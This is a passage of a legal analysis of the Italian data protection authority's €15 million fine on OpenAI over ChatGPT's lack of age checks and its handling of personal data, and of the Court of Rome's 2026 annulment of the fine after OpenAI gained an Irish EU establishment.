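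The charges of January 2024 had put more weight on the risks to children, including answers unsuited to their age. The final finding concerned the duty to verify that a user had the legal capacity to make a contract. The Garante therefore did not need an example of ChatGPT giving a child an unsuitable answer, but its finding now depended on contract law. A minor's contract generally remains valid until someone has it annulled, so a missing permission does not automatically leave the company without a valid contract. When a contract's validity is in doubt, the EDPB also suggests using another legal basis rather than an age check.

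The contract argument applies better to teenagers than to children under 13, to whom OpenAI did not offer a contract. For the younger children, the Garante faulted OpenAI for not enforcing the age limit in its own terms.

The Garante dropped its charge under Article 8, which governs children's consent and contains the GDPR's only express rule on verifying parental consent, because OpenAI relied on a contract as its legal basis instead. That choice meant OpenAI had to prove that its contracts with teenagers were valid.

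### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argued that the law did not require age verification and that ChatGPT was not aimed at minors. Its terms allowed users as young as 13, so the second argument shows at most that OpenAI did not seek out teenagers.

The company also pointed to safeguards that protected all users. It had removed erotic and illegal material from its training data, asked experts to probe its models for harmful answers, and built filters to detect content that broke its rules. Users of any age could object to OpenAI training its models on their conversations.

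In its finding on age checks, the Garante answered only the point about objecting to training, which it considered irrelevant because the breach occurred earlier, when people signed up. It did not discuss the filters there. The filters may well have reduced the risk of unsuitable answers, which the Garante had stressed in 2023, but they could not establish whether a parent had agreed to a contract.

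The Garante also replied that the lack of a common European standard was no excuse. That reply concerns how OpenAI should have checked ages, whereas OpenAI's main objection was that no law required it to check them. Articles 24 and 25 do not mention age verification, but Article 25 requires companies to take account of the available technology and the cost.

That wording somewhat favours the Garante, because asking for a date of birth would have cost little. But the Garante arguably used two general provisions to impose a duty much like the one in Article 8, which did not apply.

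### How the Garante reached €15 million

The table shows how the Garante divided the fine, and when it considered each breach complete. These dates later became important in court.

| Breach | Date complete, according to the Garante | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis identified before training on personal data | 30 November 2022 | €9 million, jointly with the next two |
| Inadequate privacy information | 30 November 2022 | Included in the €9 million |
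| No age checks | 30 November 2022 | Included in the €9 million |
| Data leak not reported to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Inadequate public information campaign | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

The Garante treated the first three breaches as one course of conduct. The GDPR then caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious breach, here the inadequate privacy information. That maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so for OpenAI it was about €38 million. The Garante did not say how much of the €9 million was for the missing age checks.

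More than a third of the fine was for OpenAI's conduct after launch. In Order 114, the Garante had told OpenAI to agree the content of an information campaign with it in advance, but OpenAI ran newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer without doing so. The Garante judged this breach serious, partly because the campaign had been a condition of ChatGPT's return to Italy. It rated OpenAI's failure to report the leak as minor, partly because the leak had put few people in Italy at risk.

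OpenAI argued that it was not at fault because it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and not foreseen its success. The Garante replied that a company must comply with data protection law before it starts using people's data, however popular the service becomes, and found OpenAI seriously negligent. It noted that ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 and that, without age checks, OpenAI had probably processed children's data.

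OpenAI also said that it had received no complaints during those four months and that users had presumably suffered no harm. The lack of complaints is weak evidence about children, since a 12-year-old who had an account without being allowed one would be unlikely to report it.

The Garante reduced the fine because OpenAI had made improvements, including better privacy notices and the April 2023 age gate. It did not list the later Yoti checks among the mitigating measures. It also did not state the amount before the reduction, so it is unknown how much the age gate lowered the fine.

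The fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. OpenAI objected that it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. The Garante removed the Italian figure from the published decision. The ratio is high partly because OpenAI introduced its paid subscription only in February 2023. In any case, the GDPR's limits on fines refer to worldwide turnover.

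Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also questioned the size of the fine, comparing it with the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a facial recognition company widely criticised for mass surveillance. It still considered the breaches, including the lack of age checks, hard to dispute.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The campaign was to explain how ChatGPT used personal data and how people could object, with no part specifically about children or age limits.

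### The suspension in 2025

OpenAI challenged Decision 755 in the Court of Rome. On 21 March 2025, a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI filed the guarantee on 22 May. The appeal automatically suspended the campaign order.

The court had planned to decide the case in December 2025 but moved the final hearing to 18 March 2026. OpenAI put forward ten grounds. The first was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

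### The lead authority and the Irish company

Under the EU's one-stop shop system, a company that handles personal data across several EU countries normally answers to one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. If it has no EU establishment, each national authority can act on its own territory, as the Garante did in March 2023.

OpenAI set up its Irish company on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak and six days before the block. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission did not formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. That was less than three weeks after the Garante sent its charges and more than eight months before the Garante imposed the fine.

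The Garante accepted that Ireland had become the lead authority, but argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before 15 February 2024 and that only continuing ones had to go to Ireland. It therefore sent the Irish authority two questions: whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR's accuracy rule, and whether OpenAI's "legitimate interests" were a valid legal basis for training its models. It kept for itself the five breaches listed in the table, including the lack of age checks.

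The Garante's date for the age breach is hard to defend. It considered the breach complete on launch day, yet when it calculated the fine it described the conduct as lasting from launch until 30 March 2023. Anyone who signed up in those four months did so without an age check, which looks more like a continuing failure than a single event. Still, the complete absence of checks ended when OpenAI added an age gate in April 2023, long before Ireland became the lead authority.

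### Why the court annulled the fine

The court ruled that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland in February 2024. The GDPR does not expressly cover a company that gains an EU establishment during an investigation, so the court relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019. The court treated the opinion, which is not binding legislation, as an authoritative guide to the regulation.

Under the opinion, a pending case passes to the authority of the country where the company creates its establishment. The first authority keeps the case only if it has already made a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but had not reached a decision by 15 February.

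The Garante based its distinction between completed and continuing breaches on a passage in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing ones. The court read "mainly" as describing how often such cases arise. A long breach is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment, but an authority may also still be investigating a completed breach when the change happens. The court's reading is reasonable, although the passage does not clearly establish that cases about completed breaches must move too.

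The court's practical argument is more persuasive. If the power to act depended on the type of breach, an authority would have to examine the substance of a case before knowing whether it had the power to decide it. The uncertainty over when the age breach ended shows this difficulty. The Garante's approach also split one investigation between two countries.

The Garante argued that the rules in force at the time of the breaches should apply. The court answered that OpenAI's new EU establishment was a change in the facts, not in the rules.

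Under the one-stop shop, national authorities can still handle cases that substantially affect people only in their own country, take urgent provisional measures, or act when the lead authority declines a case. The court found that none of these exceptions applied to the fine.

Two of the court's supporting points are weaker. It noted that other European authorities had sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland, but this does not show that they were legally obliged to transfer cases about breaches that had already ended. It also cited rulings in which Italy's highest court had upheld the Garante's powers over companies with operations in Italy. But the court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its case against OpenAI, which would have been impossible if such operations were always necessary.

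### What the court did not decide

Because the first ground was enough to annul the fine, the court did not rule on the other nine. The seventh concerned Articles 24 and 25(1), so the court did not decide whether OpenAI should have checked users' ages. It also did not decide whether the GDPR had applied to ChatGPT from launch day, whether the breaches were continuing, or whether the fine was too high.

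The court annulled only Decision 755, mentioning Orders 112 and 114 as background. It also released OpenAI's guarantee. Because the legal questions were new, it left each side to pay its own costs.

### Criticism of the ruling

Theodore Christakis, a law professor, and Giulio Monga, a data protection lawyer, criticised the judgment in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argued that the court took power away from the Garante without showing that the Irish authority had gained it. OpenAI had no recognised establishment in Ireland when the breaches occurred, and if the Irish authority cannot deal with conduct from that period, no authority can.

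This would mean that nobody could punish OpenAI for letting children sign up without age checks between November 2022 and March 2023. Ireland could still examine how the company checks ages now.

Christakis and Monga gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had no EU establishment and was under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. If DeepSeek gained a recognised establishment a month before one of those authorities fined it, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate the fine and stop the other cases. They suggested that the EU's Court of Justice might need to settle the question.

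Their concern about the gap is well founded, but they go too far in saying that the court removed the distinction between complete and continuing breaches "without examining it". The court gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, though it did not explain how Ireland could punish a breach that had ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. The EDPB's opinion provides for the new lead authority to continue a pending case, which gives some support to the view that Ireland can act on older conduct but does not settle the question.

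PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* described the sequence as a "playbook" for companies outside the EU. OpenAI's timing is weak evidence that it planned this, because it created the Irish company before the Garante intervened. By 15 December 2023, weeks before it received the charges, it had also prepared a European privacy notice to take effect on 15 February 2024. Another company could still use the same sequence deliberately.

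### The case for the ruling

The law firm ADVANT Nctm supported the court's approach in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). It argued that the date of a final decision gives companies and authorities an objective test, whereas the type of breach can be disputed. It also stressed that only Italy continued its case after Ireland became the lead authority.

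ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches, including the lack of age verification, and said the case file was merely changing hands. The judgment does not guarantee this, since the court did not order a transfer. The Garante also had not included the age breach among the matters it sent to Ireland. The firm called the speed of obtaining recognition a "strategic lever" for companies, which nearly concedes the critics' point about timing.

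### A possible appeal and the Irish authority

According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante received the judgment on 19 March 2026 but could not yet assess whether to appeal because the court had not released its reasons. The full reasons became public on 28 May. In June, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. It is unclear whether it did.

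It is also uncertain whether the Irish authority has opened a case about ChatGPT and minors. Cross-Border Data Forum found that, by March 2026, no European authority other than the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The Irish authority had intervened against other AI developers without fining them. In two 2024 cases that did not concern age checks, it persuaded Meta to pause training on European users' public posts and went to court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot, Grok.

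Critics doubt that Ireland will act firmly. PPC Land cited the privacy group noyb's figure that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had announced against large companies. Many of those fines were still under appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of how the Irish authority would handle ChatGPT.

The Garante may still be able to act on ChatGPT's current age checks in some cases. OpenAI requires users in Italy to verify their ages through a system specific to that country, so a fault in it might substantially affect only people there and fall within the exception for local cases. Even then, the Garante would first have to inform the Irish authority, which could choose to handle the case itself.
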